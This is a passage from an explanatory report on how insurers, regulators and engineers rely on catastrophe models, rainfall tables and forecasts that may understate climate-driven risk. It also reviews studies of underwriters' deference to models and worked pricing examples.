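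The method also makes the forecast's accuracy matter more. Under the old rules, operators ignored the forecast and kept the flood space empty, so it was available even when a storm wasn't predicted. Under the new ones, several good seasons may persuade operators that keeping the full 11,650 acre-feet is normal, and they may check less carefully whether this week's forecast is as reliable as the last. Their incentives encourage this too, since every annual report shows the water they save but not a small increase in flood risk. Garcia and colleagues similarly caution against relying too heavily on adaptive rules, which can make a river seem safer and leave people with less experience of coping when the rules fail.

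Relying on forecasts is more reasonable in some places than in others. Talbot and Yeates report that forecasts of heavy rain are most accurate in the western United States, where mountains and long bands of moist air from the Pacific make storms more predictable. They are less accurate in the centre and southeast. Yet a 2024 law requires the Corps to include forecast-informed operations, as far as practicable, whenever it updates the manual for a reservoir it owns or operates. The Corps is screening sites for forecast accuracy and for how quickly operators can release water.

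A five-day forecast starts from today's atmosphere, so it depends less on an old climate baseline than a seasonal runoff equation does. But the Corps's national comparison of forecast accuracy uses rainfall from 2000 to 2019. An operator who trusts a forecast because of that comparison assumes that future storms will be about as predictable as storms in those years.

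## How a catastrophe model becomes a premium, and what underwriters do with it

Insurers' own claims records rarely contain enough severe events to estimate the risk directly, so insurers rely on catastrophe models. Actuaries and underwriters turn the modelled loss into a premium, and they can change the number at several points in the process.

### From simulated events to insured losses

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of simulated events, such as thousands of possible hurricanes, each with a track, a strength and a yearly rate. Modelers take the rates largely from the historical record and use physics to add events that the record is too short to contain. The catalogue can therefore include a storm stronger than any observed, but with a rate that still reflects an older climate.

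For each event, the model calculates the intensity, such as peak wind speed or flood depth, at every insured address. A damage function then converts the intensity into the share of the building's value lost. Modelers fit these functions to past claims, so old building methods and repair costs can also distort them.

Poor data about the buildings causes further errors. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by a working party of Oxford academics and people from the insurance industry, warns that some models replace a missing detail with the average for the area. Insurers can then misprice a whole class of buildings without noticing, especially if they all fill the gap in the same way. An address recorded only by county is nearly useless for estimating flood risk, because water depth can differ greatly between neighbouring streets.

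The model next applies the policy terms. Suppose it estimates that a storm would do $40,000 of damage to a house whose owner pays the first $25,000. The insurer would then pay $15,000. If the true damage is 25% higher, at $50,000, the insurer pays $25,000, which is 67% more. A modest error in the wind speed or the damage function can become a large error in the insured loss.

Adding up the payments on all policies gives the insurer's loss from each event, Lᵢ. With λᵢ as the event's yearly rate, the average annual loss is

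AAL = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₙLₙ

The same list of events gives the chance of a very large loss. To find it for some amount x, the model adds the rates of all events that cost more than x. If that total is ν(x) and events occur independently, the probability of at least one such loss in a year is

1 − e^(−ν(x))

Insurers usually start from the average annual loss when they set a premium. They use rarer losses, such as the loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year, to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy.

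### From the loss to the premium

Take an invented portfolio that only two storms can damage:

| | Loss | Yearly rate in the model | Average yearly cost | Average yearly cost if both rates are 40% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | $100 million | 0.05 (1 in 20) | $5 million | $7 million |
| Severe storm | $500 million | 0.01 (1 in 100) | $5 million | $7 million |
| Total | | | $10 million | $14 million |

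The insurer adds a loading of 20% to the modelled $10 million to cover expenses, the cost of capital and profit, and charges $12 million. If warming has already raised both rates by 40%, the expected loss is $14 million, and the insurer loses an average of $2 million a year before expenses. With the same loading, the premium should be $16.8 million.

The mistake would not show up in the capital calculation for this portfolio. The loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded is $500 million at either set of rates, because the model contains no larger event. A real model has thousands of events, so this loss would normally rise with the average loss, though not necessarily in proportion.

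The insurer would also be slow to discover it from experience. The chance of ten years without either storm is about 55% at the old rates and still 43% at the higher rates. In such a decade the insurer would collect $120 million and pay no storm claims, which could easily persuade its managers that the price was too high.

The 40% figure is only an illustration. The real change depends on the hazard and the place, and a model's rates may also have been wrong before the climate shifted.

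### Where people can change the number

Many insurers add a percentage to modelled losses for whatever they think the model misses. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) covers insurers in Bermuda, a centre of the reinsurance business. It found that individual companies added an average of 11.92% when they totalled their exposure to disasters, down from 12.30% in 2023. The regulator still describes an upward trend since 2020, which it attributes to rising claims costs, climate change and "secondary perils", meaning smaller and more frequent hazards such as hail and wildfire.

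Insurers as organisations evidently correct their models. But an average doesn't show whether anyone worked out the correction for a particular hazard, and a standard percentage can become a default that people stop checking. Adding 11.92% to the modelled loss in the example raises it to about $11.2 million, well short of $14 million.

A percentage is also a poor remedy for a loss that the model leaves out completely. In 2011, floods in Thailand swamped industrial estates built on former rice fields. Manufacturers elsewhere lost income because their Thai suppliers had stopped production, and some were insured against this. As the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party explains, property catastrophe models did not account for such claims. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated its liability for the floods at £1.4 billion. This would be automation bias only if underwriters had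 taken the absence of a modelled loss as evidence that they were safe, and the working party's white paper does not establish what they believed.

An individual underwriter has less freedom than the insurer. *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters* (Larzelere, 2021), a master's thesis, describes how companies limit their underwriters through written guidelines and personal letters of authority, which usually reflect the underwriter's experience. A guideline might allow a discount of at most 10%. If the company in the example put the same limit on increases, an underwriter who was certain that storms had become more frequent could raise the $12 million premium only to $13.2 million, still below the expected loss.

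### What studies of underwriters have found

Few researchers have observed underwriters using a model. Lo, Patel and Calder (2021), in *Judgmental Topics In P&C Companies*, say that the actuarial literature rarely reports scientific studies of how experts reach their judgments. They surveyed 120 people at one global company, about half of them underwriters and half analysts. The survey compared the two groups' predictions but did not measure how much either group trusted a model.

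The most direct way to study how closely underwriters follow catastrophe models is to compare actual policies with the modelled losses behind them. *The underwriter and the models* (Armstrong, Weick and colleagues, 2017) does this for some of the catastrophe policies that a major reinsurer had written since 2006, and also examines when underwriters departed from the models. The data come from real decisions with money at stake, but the public abstract gives no results, so it can't support a claim in either direction. Policy data alone also can't show why a price is close to the modelled loss. The underwriter could have trusted the model blindly, checked it carefully and found nothing wrong, or worked in a market where nobody could charge more.

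An experiment can separate some of these explanations. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist at Oxford, ran a pilot study of underwriters in or before 2015. According to MS Amlin, the insurer that commissioned the research, the underwriters estimated the expected loss with and without the model's output, using the information a broker normally submits, including past claims. The researchers also varied whether the underwriters could see the market price and whether they had five minutes or an hour, and repeated some scenarios to see whether people gave the same answer twice.

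The underwriters relied on the model's output less than the researchers had feared. They tended to ignore the market price, and when they had enough other evidence they mostly avoided anchoring on the modelled figure. This is the best direct evidence against the idea that underwriters simply copy a catastrophe model, but it is limited. MS Amlin's account gives no sample size or figures, and "less than feared" depends on how much reliance the researchers feared. The participants were also estimating risk in an exercise, where they could not lose a client by quoting too much or embarrass themselves by contradicting the company's model.

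Those pressures may matter more than trust. MS Amlin's *Don't trust the autopilot* describes models as the source of "standard wisdom" in insurance and reports that underwriters see departing from them as a serious personal risk. An underwriter who loses money after overriding the model has to explain why, without the excuse that everyone else made the same mistake. The same person might therefore challenge a model in an experiment but accept it at work.

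Larzelere's survey is consistent with this, although it did not concern climate. He questioned 46 commercial casualty underwriters, who insure businesses mainly against claims for injury or damage to others. Their companies had introduced predictive analytics, software that scores or prices a risk from large amounts of past data. The underwriters often deferred to the software when they disagreed with its result, which left them frustrated and ambivalent towards it.

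These underwriters formed their own view and then gave it up, so their behaviour looks more like deference to company rules than automation bias. The survey does not show that they were right and the software wrong. Most respondents said they still did their job as before and treated the software as a complement. More worryingly, a sizeable share spent less time on underwriting because they knew the model's output would override their judgement. Underwriters who stop examining cases will also stop finding the ones the model gets wrong. A rule that forbids overriding the model can therefore produce complacency even among people who distrust it.

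Larzelere chose his respondents deliberately rather than at random, and they reported their own behaviour. The results show that this kind of deference occurs in insurance, but not how common it is, least of all among people who underwrite flood and storm risk.

### How much underwriters disagree

*So, you think you can underwrite?*, by Pui and Feddersen, found large differences in how underwriters price the same risk, which would not occur if they merely repeated a shared model's output. The survey gave underwriters realistic cases and compared their answers with their performance records. People expected a colleague's estimate of the cost to differ from their own by 27% on average, but the actual difference was as high as 79%.

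If the difference is measured against the average of the two estimates, as is common in such studies, one underwriter might put the invented portfolio's expected loss at $6 million and another at $14 million. The second estimate would be correct for the new climate, possibly by accident. When underwriters differ this much, a company could not detect a 40% change in storm rates by asking a few of them whether the model's figure felt right.

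Pui and Feddersen wrote with natural catastrophes and large commercial risks in mind, so their findings are more relevant to climate than Larzelere's. But they give no sample size and do not say whether the test cases included a model's output. The disagreement may show what happens when underwriters have to work without a model, so we cannot conclude from it that they ignore models.

The disagreement is also a good reason to use models, because a consistent tool removes much of the random variation between people. That variation costs insurers money because the errors don't cancel out. Customers are more likely to accept a quote that is too low than one that is too high, so insurers tend to end up with the underpriced policies. A model replaces these scattered errors with a shared one. This is an improvement as long as the shared error is small, but a changing climate can make it larger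 while the model remains just as consistent.

Pui and Feddersen also describe how two people can review a model's figure without either assessing it afresh. An underwriter starts from the output, adjusts it, and refers the case to a more senior colleague, who sees it as the first underwriter has framed it. The senior colleague may look mainly for information that confirms an existing view. In their experience, underwriters are also too ready to give credit for flood defences and other protective measures that nobody has fully tested. Doing so lowers the model's loss estimate, which may already be too low.

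### When underwriters see more than one estimate

Insurers charge more when they can see that an estimate is uncertain. *Reasoning about extreme events*, a review by Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues of research on catastrophe risk, describes a 2011 experiment by Laure Cabantous and colleagues in which insurers set premiums after reading estimates from two actuaries. In one version, both actuaries put the yearly chance of a loss at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The insurers charged more in both uncertain versions, and for catastrophes they charged the most when the actuaries disagreed.

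Part of that increase is arithmetic, because the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss a quarter higher than at 1%. The experiment still suggests that insurers can be less cautious when they are given a single precise figure. Climate change makes the rate of severe storms more uncertain. If the software shows only one average annual loss, the underwriter may never see that uncertainty, but two models with different storm rates would show it.

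Memory is a less dependable source of caution. Vasiljevic and colleagues note that premiums rose after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which other researchers have attributed partly to the vividness of the disaster, and that reinsurance prices tend to fall as time passes after a disaster. This is partly because disasters use up insurers' capital and quiet years restore it. But people who judge a rare event from their own experience also tend to give it too little weight. An insurer that has paid £20 million for reinsurance over ten years without a claim may decide that the cover is too expensive. Underwriters are therefore likely to be least inclined to override a model after a long calm, when its old storm rates have gone untested for longest.

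### The autopilot account

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party calls the danger of passive reliance the "autopilot problem". When a company introduces a system to do a person's task, that person becomes an overseer. Overseers get little feedback on decisions of their own, so they lose the skill to make such decisions, as Bainbridge had warned of operators in automated plants.

The working party included academics and people from insurers, brokers, model vendors, a rating agency and the Bank of England, and most of its experience was in catastrophe modelling in the London market. It listed several factors that should make the problem better or worse, including whether underwriters can estimate a risk before they see the model's output, whether anyone writes a commentary to go with the figures, and how well underwriters and modellers communicate.

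The white paper gives the example of a chief underwriting officer who receives a quarterly report on the company's risks, with the chief pricing actuary's commentary on the limits of the analysis. With faster software, the officer can call up the same figures every day, but without the commentary. Daily figures are useful for watching a portfolio, but the officer may start to use them for strategic decisions that need the quarterly report.

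This account of how skill and attention could decline is plausible, and it agrees with the experiments on pilots and doctors, but the direct evidence from insurance is weaker. Sandberg's pilot study, which the working party drew on, suggested that underwriters stayed more independent than one would expect from this account. The participants may have learned the work before models dominated it, in which case the decline would appear only in the next generation.

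A more recent survey shows that underwriters worry about this. hyperexponential (2026), which sells underwriting software, commissioned a survey of 350 senior underwriters in Britain and the United States in June 2026. Insurance Business' *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*, which appears to cover the same survey, reports that 44% named the loss of senior colleagues' judgment among their top three concerns, and 40% named AI making decisions too early. hyperexponential has an interest in these answers because it says its product strengthens judgment. The survey covers commercial and specialty insurance in general, and it records fears, not a measured loss of skill in pricing floods or fires.

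Checking can also fail because people look for errors selectively. MS Amlin's *Calculating risk* warns that underwriters tend to search a model for the errors they expect and play down results that contradict their beliefs. The white paper cites the example of JP Morgan, which had wanted a lower risk figure and in 2012 understated its risk because a faulty spreadsheet formula halved a measure of volatility.

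Insurers have a similar reason to check some model results more closely than others. If a new version of a hurricane model raises estimated losses by 40%, policies become harder to sell, so brokers, underwriters and managers will ask what is wrong with the new version. The old version may not get the same scrutiny, because it produces the figure everybody expects.

### The scorecard and its limits

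To help companies notice such habits, the working party designed a ten-item scorecard. A company scores itself from 0 to 5 on each item, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and divides by five. The maximum total, 100, represents the greatest risk. The working party set the weights by combining expert opinion, a simulation of the insurance market and data from the pilot study. Most of the items concern data, competition and the variety of models in use, but two concern how people treat the output.

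The autopilot item measures the share of important information from a model that arrives too often for anyone to review, explain and challenge it, for example weekly or more frequently. Scores run from 0 for none of the information to 5 for all of it. The white paper's fictional company has a share of about 60%, which scores 3. The item has a weight of 10, so this adds six points to the company's total of 61.6. Cutting the share to 20% would lower the total by four points.

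The other item measures the chance that someone will carefully check a decision that looks normal. A company that checks at least one in 10 of these decisions scores 0, and one that checks fewer than one in 1,000 scores 5. The fictional company checks about one in 1,000 and scores 4. This item is more relevant to the climate problem, because an output based on outdated storm rates will usually look normal.

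How often a figure is produced is only a rough sign of passive reliance. A team that knows its portfolio well may examine a weekly figure closely, and a board may approve an annual one without reading the commentary. A catastrophe model that an insurer runs once a year, with a well-written report, would get the best autopilot score even if all its storm rates came from the last century. A good score is therefore no evidence that a number is right, though the scorecard can prompt a company to ask whether people have time to question it.

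The working party itself advised against using the scorecard to compare companies or make decisions, and said that using it for regulation would be unwise even if its statistics were perfect. It cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A company under pressure to improve its autopilot score could switch from weekly to fortnightly reports and change nothing else. The working party suggested that regulators might ask insurers to describe in words how they depend on models, but warned that this too could turn into box-ticking.

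### Scores for a single house

A home policy, unlike a large commercial one, usually can't justify hours of an underwriter's time, so insurers increasingly rely on a score for the individual property. Image-recognition software may check an aerial photograph for the material and condition of the roof, overhanging trees, or brush close to the walls. A flood score uses features such as elevation and distance from a river. A statistical model then relates these features to past losses and reduces them to a number or a grade. The insurer might decline every house above a certain wildfire score, or refer those houses to an underwriter.

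When software automatically declines to insure a house, no underwriter is involved who could defer to the score. Any automation bias then lies with the people who chose the score and the cut-off, and they may not review either for years. A fixed cut-off also treats houses just above and just below it very differently, although the score is seldom precise enough to distinguish their risks.

An insurer can almost never tell from the claims on one house whether its score was right. Suppose one vendor's model puts the yearly chance that a house will burn at 0.5%, and another's puts it at 1%. The chance that the house will survive ten years is 95% on the first estimate and 90% on the second. A fair comparison would need both vendors' scores for the same large group of houses, recorded before the fires, and a full record of which houses burned. Even a large group can mislead, because one fire can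 destroy many houses. If a test includes 5,000 destroyed homes, they may all have burned in two fires, and the result may depend on the wind and drought of those particular weeks. If both vendors give a house the same grade, that is only weak evidence that the grade is right, since both may have fitted their models to the same past fires.

A regulation that California adopted in 2022 requires insurers to tell homeowners their wildfire score and let them appeal it. An owner can tell the insurer that its photograph is old, that the roof is new or that the brush has gone, and the insurer can correct these input errors by checking the property. But the owner cannot show that the model gives too much weight to brush or that its fire rates come from a cooler period, and the employee who handles the appeal may not be able to either.

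Appeals also correct only the errors that make a house look too risky. People complain when a score raises their premium or leads the insurer to drop them, but an owner whose house has been rated too safe has no reason to object. If warming has made fires more likely than the model assumes, the houses with misleadingly good scores are the ones the insurer most needs to find. To find them, it would have to inspect a sample of the houses with good scores.

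## Why insurers and regulators lean on the same few models

An insurer that doubts a catastrophe model's estimates of storm frequency still has to buy reinsurance, keep its credit rating and get its prices approved by a regulator. All of this is easier with a model that reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators already know. The industry can therefore keep relying on a few models even if many of their users are sceptical.

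### How one model becomes the standard

Three vendors, RMS (now owned by Moody's), AIR (part of Verisk) and EQECAT, dominated catastrophe modelling in the 2010s. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) cites surveys by Bermuda's regulator in which the share of firms using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using all three fell from 21% to zero.

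Buyers and rating agencies also push insurers toward the same few models. In *Blind Faith*, Leonard (2015) recounts a 2007 warning by Richard Trubshaw, an underwriter at Lloyd's, that buyers, sellers and brokers sometimes based their strategies on one model with an 80% market share, and that rating agencies pushed them further toward it. Trubshaw's syndicate also used its own models, which put the loss from a Category 5 hurricane striking Houston at $93 billion. That was close to the $96 billion in Lloyd's own scenario, while a leading vendor's model put the loss at $42 billion. No storm of that strength has struck Houston since, so nobody knows which figure was closest. But an insurer that priced for $93 billion would probably have struggled to sell cover to buyers whose brokers showed them the $42 billion estimate.

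Governments can also standardise the assumptions in models. According to Leonard, vendors could sell an earthquake model in Japan only if it adopted the government's official view, which ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake near the country. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake reached that magnitude. A Japanese insurer that distrusted the official view would still have found no commercial model without it, so its reliance on such a model would not have been automation bias.

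The cost of approval may also discourage insurers from using several models. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital, a firm that calculates its own capital requirement needs approval for the models it uses. Cundy, in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, quotes Dickie Whitaker, who runs Oasis, an open platform for catastrophe models, as saying that the expense of approving several models had made reliance on one more common. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, rejected this claim. The Bermuda figures cannot settle the dispute, because Bermuda sets its own rules and the trend there began before Solvency II took effect in 2016.

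### A simulated market with one to four models

Heinrich and colleagues built a simulated insurance market to test the danger of sharing a risk model. The market contains 20,000 properties of equal value in four regions, and catastrophes strike each region at random. Each insurer or reinsurer uses one risk model, which underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three. For each region, the firm uses its model to estimate the loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded. It accepts new business only if its capital is at least twice the largest of these estimates.

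In one version of the market, every firm uses the same model. In the others, firms divide among two, three or four models that are equally accurate overall but underestimate risk in different regions. The researchers ran each version 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months per run, with the same catastrophes in every version. They treated bankruptcies in consecutive months as one event and counted events in which more than 10% of firms failed.

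| Models in use | Events with over 10% of firms failing | Uninsured properties, compared with one model | Insurers in business, compared with one model | Insurers' spare capital, compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | – | – | – |
| Two | 3,013 | −25% | +18% | +36% |
| Three | 1,981 | −40% | +22% | +48% |
| Four | 1,561 | −50% | +21% | +55% |

The failure counts for two and three models come from the 2019 preprint by Heinrich and colleagues. The average run had 10.5 of these large failures with one model and 3.9 with four. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, but they involved fewer firms with four models. When every firm uses the same model, a catastrophe in the region it underestimates leaves them all short of capital, whereas with four models only about a quarter of firms have underestimated the risk there.

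Reinsurance spread losses more widely, but a failing reinsurer could also bring down its customers. With four models, large failures were 27% more common in a market with reinsurance than in one without it.

The safety margin mattered even more than the number of models. When firms held capital equal to the modelled loss instead of twice that amount, the preprint reported 22,486 large failures with one model and 10,323 with four. Firms that shared one model but held twice the modelled loss failed together less often than firms that used four models and held only the modelled loss. A regulator worried about a shared error could ask for more capital as well as more models, although extra capital makes insurance more expensive.

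The mechanism probably applies to real markets wherever models make different mistakes, but the percentages do not. Heinrich and colleagues describe their market as hypothetical and did not calibrate it to data from a real one. MS Amlin, the insurer that commissioned the research on underwriters, also paid for this work. More importantly, the researchers designed the models to be wrong about different regions, whereas real vendors fit their hurricane models to much the same short record. If warming has raised the rate of severe storms above the rate in that record, four vendors may all underestimate the risk to the same coast.

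The simulated firms also used their models only to decide how much business to accept. Premiums were the same in every region and depended on the industry's total capital. The simulation therefore shows how a shared error can affect solvency and the supply of insurance, but not whether it makes premiums too low.

INET Oxford, the institute behind the study, called on regulators to encourage a wider set of approved models. EIOPA replied that the quality of the models mattered as well as their number. Whether their errors are independent also matters. J.B. Crozet, who led underwriting modelling at Amlin, told Leonard about a colleague whose rough estimate of a terrorism risk came close to the result of an elaborate commercial model. Crozet found this more reassuring than agreement between several models trained on the same data.

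### The five-year hurricane forecasts

Vendors have also tried to correct for the historical record, but their early results were poor. The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion in the United States. In 2006 all three leading vendors introduced models that replaced the long-term average rate of hurricanes with a forecast for the next five years.

Clark (2009), a catastrophe modeller who later sold competing models, described how AIR, EQECAT and RMS raised their hurricane loss estimates. AIR based its forecast on sea surface temperatures, which increased its estimate of average national losses by 40%. EQECAT's estimate rose by 35% to 37%. RMS asked a panel of hurricane experts to agree on a hurricane rate, and its national estimate rose by about 40%, with larger increases in Florida and along the Gulf Coast. RMS recommended the new rates to insurers, reinsurers,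 rating agencies and regulators for all standard uses. Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006) reports that a second panel, made up of seven scientists, met in October 2006 and that RMS kept its forecast for 2007 to 2011.

Clark wrote that the higher losses disrupted insurance markets on the coast. The effect on prices is hard to isolate, because the losses of 2004 and 2005 had used up insurers' capital and would have made cover more expensive anyway.

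The next three seasons were mostly quiet:

| Total for 2006–2008 | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes striking the US | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses ($ billion) | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42 | 13.3 |

Clark calculated the vendors' figures by applying their increases in average losses to the long-term averages. This probably overstates the number of hurricanes the vendors expected, since they attributed part of the increase in losses to stronger storms. The long-term average was also far too high for these years, though not as far off as the forecasts.

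In a December 2007 reply, which Pielke (2007) published in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*, Robert Muir-Wood of RMS objected that two quiet years proved nothing. He was right that the evidence was weak. If hurricanes strike independently and average 7.2 every three years, the chance of four or fewer in three years is about 16%. If they average 5.1, the chance is 42%. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take about 25 years of hurricane data, far longer than the forecast period.

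This objection also counts against the forecasts, because nobody could have known they were better than the average when RMS recommended them for general use. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who took part in the 2008 panel, judged the RMS forecast a failure after four seasons. Pielke (2009) calculated that only a 2010 season with at least $23 billion in insured losses could make the five-year total look right, and put the chance of that at about 6%. No hurricane struck the United States in 2010. In *82 billion prediction*, Pielke (2010) urged RMS to abandon the practice, partly because some of its clients benefited from forecasts of above-average risk. He described the appearance of a conflict of interest but did not show that it had influenced the experts.

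In 2007, AIR dropped the five-year forecast of sea temperatures from its method and reduced its increase to 16%. The vendors' increases in 2008 therefore ranged from 16% to 40%, and an insurer that looked at only one of them would not have seen how uncertain the correction was. The vendors had good reason to ask whether a century of hurricane records was still a fair guide. But an insurer that adopted the new rates without asking how well anyone could forecast hurricane strikes trusted its vendor as uncritically as one that never questioned the old average.

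### What regulators check

A Florida commission reviews hurricane models before insurers can use them to justify home insurance rates. RMS submitted its five-year model in 2006 but later withdrew it, and by June 2009 the commission had not accepted a five-year model from any vendor, according to Clark. This kept an unproven forecast out of Florida's home insurance rates, but the rates still depended on the assumption that the long-term average still held. Reviewers can check a model's data and calculations, but they cannot observe the true rate of severe storms.

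California used to require insurers to base their wildfire rates on past losses, while every other state allowed catastrophe models. A regulation that took effect in December 2024 allowed them in California too, on condition that insurers write more policies in areas at high risk of fire. The California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) describes a six-month public review of models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. Any insurer can now use these three models, which must account for measures that reduce fire risk. The old method ignored those measures.

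The review can establish that a model is well documented and gives credit for a cleared yard or a fire-resistant roof, but not that it has the right yearly probability of a fire that destroys a whole town. Approval elsewhere adds some reassurance, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that 24 other states had accepted Karen Clark & Company's wildfire model for rate filings. But if some of those states relied on earlier approvals, they did not provide 24 independent checks.

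Mercury Insurance was the first company to file under the new rules. It used Verisk's model and asked for an average rate increase of 6.9% (Insurance Journal, *Mercury Seeks 6.9% Rate Increase Based on New Cat Modeling Regulation*, 2025). The state approved the filing in December 2025, and Mercury promised to write more than 6,000 new policies within two years and 38,000 in the long term (*Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage*, 2025). By May 2026, nine insurance groups had sought increases of 6.9% or less (California Department of Insurance, 2026).

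The 6.9% figure probably reflects more than the models. California law lets consumers force a hearing on a home insurance increase above 7%, so insurers have a strong reason to request slightly less. The modelled cost may therefore be higher than the price they requested, and these modest increases are not evidence that the models estimate the risk correctly.

California also plans a public wildfire model, which could give regulators an estimate from outside the industry. The governor signed the law for it in autumn 2025, and in March 2026 the California Department of Insurance began looking for universities to lead the work.

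The federal flood insurance programme uses models to set its own prices. Its Risk Rating 2.0 system, introduced in October 2021, replaced rates based mainly on flood zones with a price for each property. The system combines several catastrophe models with details such as elevation and distance from water, so it depends less on any one vendor. Owners can correct a wrong elevation but have to trust the flood probabilities. The law limits most homeowners' increases to 18% a year, so many may pay less than the modelled price for years.

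Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority leaves more of the checking to insurers. It told Cundy that it expects them to test a vendor's model against their own properties and past losses, and encourages them to add their own view of the risk. It also runs stress tests with models from outside the dominant vendors, and does its own research, for example on whether hurricanes come in clusters. These checks work best for common losses, so insurers still take a model's estimate of a 200-year storm largely on trust.

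### Charging for doubt about the model

Approval tells an insurer that it can use a model, but not how much to add to the price in case the model is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that standard pricing methods leave this doubt out. A common formula in catastrophe reinsurance is

price = expected loss + k × standard deviation of the loss

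where k is a loading that depends on the insurer's capital costs and existing business. The standard deviation covers bad luck, such as two severe storms in one year. It does not cover the possibility that the storm rates themselves are wrong, because the formula takes both the expected loss and the standard deviation from a single set of probabilities.

Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes that the main database of hurricanes striking the US Atlantic coast contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Vendors often average several models, giving more weight to those that better reproduce past events. He objects that the models may be too different to average meaningfully, that the record is too short to show which is best, and that almost any reasonable answer can rank first under some scoring method.

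His proposal starts by ranking sets of estimates by the confidence they deserve. For the yearly chance of a flood, a narrow set might contain only 25%, and a wider one everything from 20% to 30%. Scientists can be more confident in the wider set. The insurer then decides how much confidence it needs, which should be greater when it has more to lose, and chooses the smallest set that meets that level. It calculates a price from each estimate in the set and charges at least the highest of these prices.

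The invented portfolio of two storms shows the difference this makes. Suppose one model gives the original storm rates, a second gives rates 40% higher and a third gives rates 20% lower. If k is 0.1, the formula produces these prices:

| Storm rates | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10 million | $54.8 million | $15.5 million |
| 40% higher | $14 million | $64.8 million | $20.5 million |
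| 20% lower | $8 million | $49.0 million | $12.9 million |
| Average of the three | $10.7 million | $56.6 million | $16.3 million |

An insurer that averages the rates charges $16.3 million. Under Bradley's method, an insurer that needs enough confidence to include all three models charges at least $20.5 million. He applies the same approach to capital, so the insurer holds enough to keep its risk of ruin acceptably low under every estimate in the set.

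Competition limits how far an insurer can follow this advice. Bradley accepts that individual insurers usually have to charge the market price, so the calculation mainly shows them how much business to accept at that price. A very wide set of estimates could also make insurance unaffordable. He leaves scientists to rank the estimates, but gives insurers no detailed procedure for using the ranking to choose a set of models. The method also accounts only for uncertainty reflected in the chosen models. If all three use the same outdated storm rates, even the highest price they produce may be too low.

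Insurers can reply that models are still better than unaided judgment, which varies widely from one underwriter to the next. Clark criticized the five-year forecasts but considered catastrophe models valuable because they give insurers a consistent basis for decisions. Insurers also adjust the models' output, as Bermuda's companies do. Bradley accepts that insurers already charge extra for uncertain risks, although he finds little sign that they have explicit procedures for deciding how much.

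This is a good defence of using models, but a weaker one of relying on blending to correct them. If n models have errors of the same typical size s, and r is the correlation between any two of those errors, the typical error of their average is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

If four models each have a typical error of 30% and their errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the error to 15%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for models fitted to the same storms, the average still has an error of about 28%. If all four models underestimate the loss by a further 20% because they share an old baseline, averaging them does not remove that 20%.

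## Design rainfall, flood maps and engineering software

An engineer sizing a storm drain usually works from one official rainfall table, named in the local code, rather than comparing several models. The many people who review the design before the drain is built use the same table.

### From a rain gauge to a pipe

On 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain, but the archive listed 1.10. According to the *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NOAA staff were restoring this and other lost storms in early 2026 as they revised the rainfall tables for several eastern states. One reading can matter because estimates of rare storms depend heavily on the few largest values in a record. Comparing each gauge with its neighbours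 helps NOAA find such errors.

Statisticians turn the gauge records into a table of rainfall by duration and return period. Suppose that for an invented site the table gives 90 mm an hour for the 10-year storm lasting 15 minutes, which is how long water takes to cross a 10-hectare housing estate and reach the outlet. For small areas, engineers commonly turn rain into flow with the "rational method":

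Q = C × i × A / 360

Q is the peak flow in cubic metres a second, i the rainfall in millimetres an hour, A the area in hectares, and C the share of the rain that runs off. If C is 0.6, the flow is 1.5 cubic metres a second. On a slope of 0.5%, a concrete pipe needs a diameter of about 955 mm to carry that flow when full. If the next size on sale is 1,050 mm, the engineer orders that.

The required pipe diameter is proportional to the flow raised to the power of 3/8, so it rises much more slowly than the rainfall. If the rain is 20% heavier, the pipe needs to be only 7% wider, which is still within the 1,050 mm that the engineer has ordered. If the rain is 30% heavier, the pipe needs to be 1,053 mm wide, which requires the next size up. Correcting the rainfall figure is therefore fairly cheap while the pipe is only on a drawing, but once the pipe is under a road, the correction requires digging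 up the road.

The engineer could question the number at five points. The costs are rough judgments for a small project:

| Point | Question to ask | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge record | Is a known storm missing? | Days or weeks in archives, which few clients will pay for |
| Published table | When do the data end, and how wide is the error band? | Minutes to look up, but a replacement estimate needs a specialist, and the engineer may be liable for it |
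| Software default | Which edition of the table has the program loaded? | Minutes, plus new model runs if the edition is old |
| Code requirement | Is a 10-year storm enough for this street? | A larger structure, a longer review and perhaps a dispute with the client |
| Pipe size | Would the next size up help? | More material, and possible liability if the extra flow floods a neighbour downstream |

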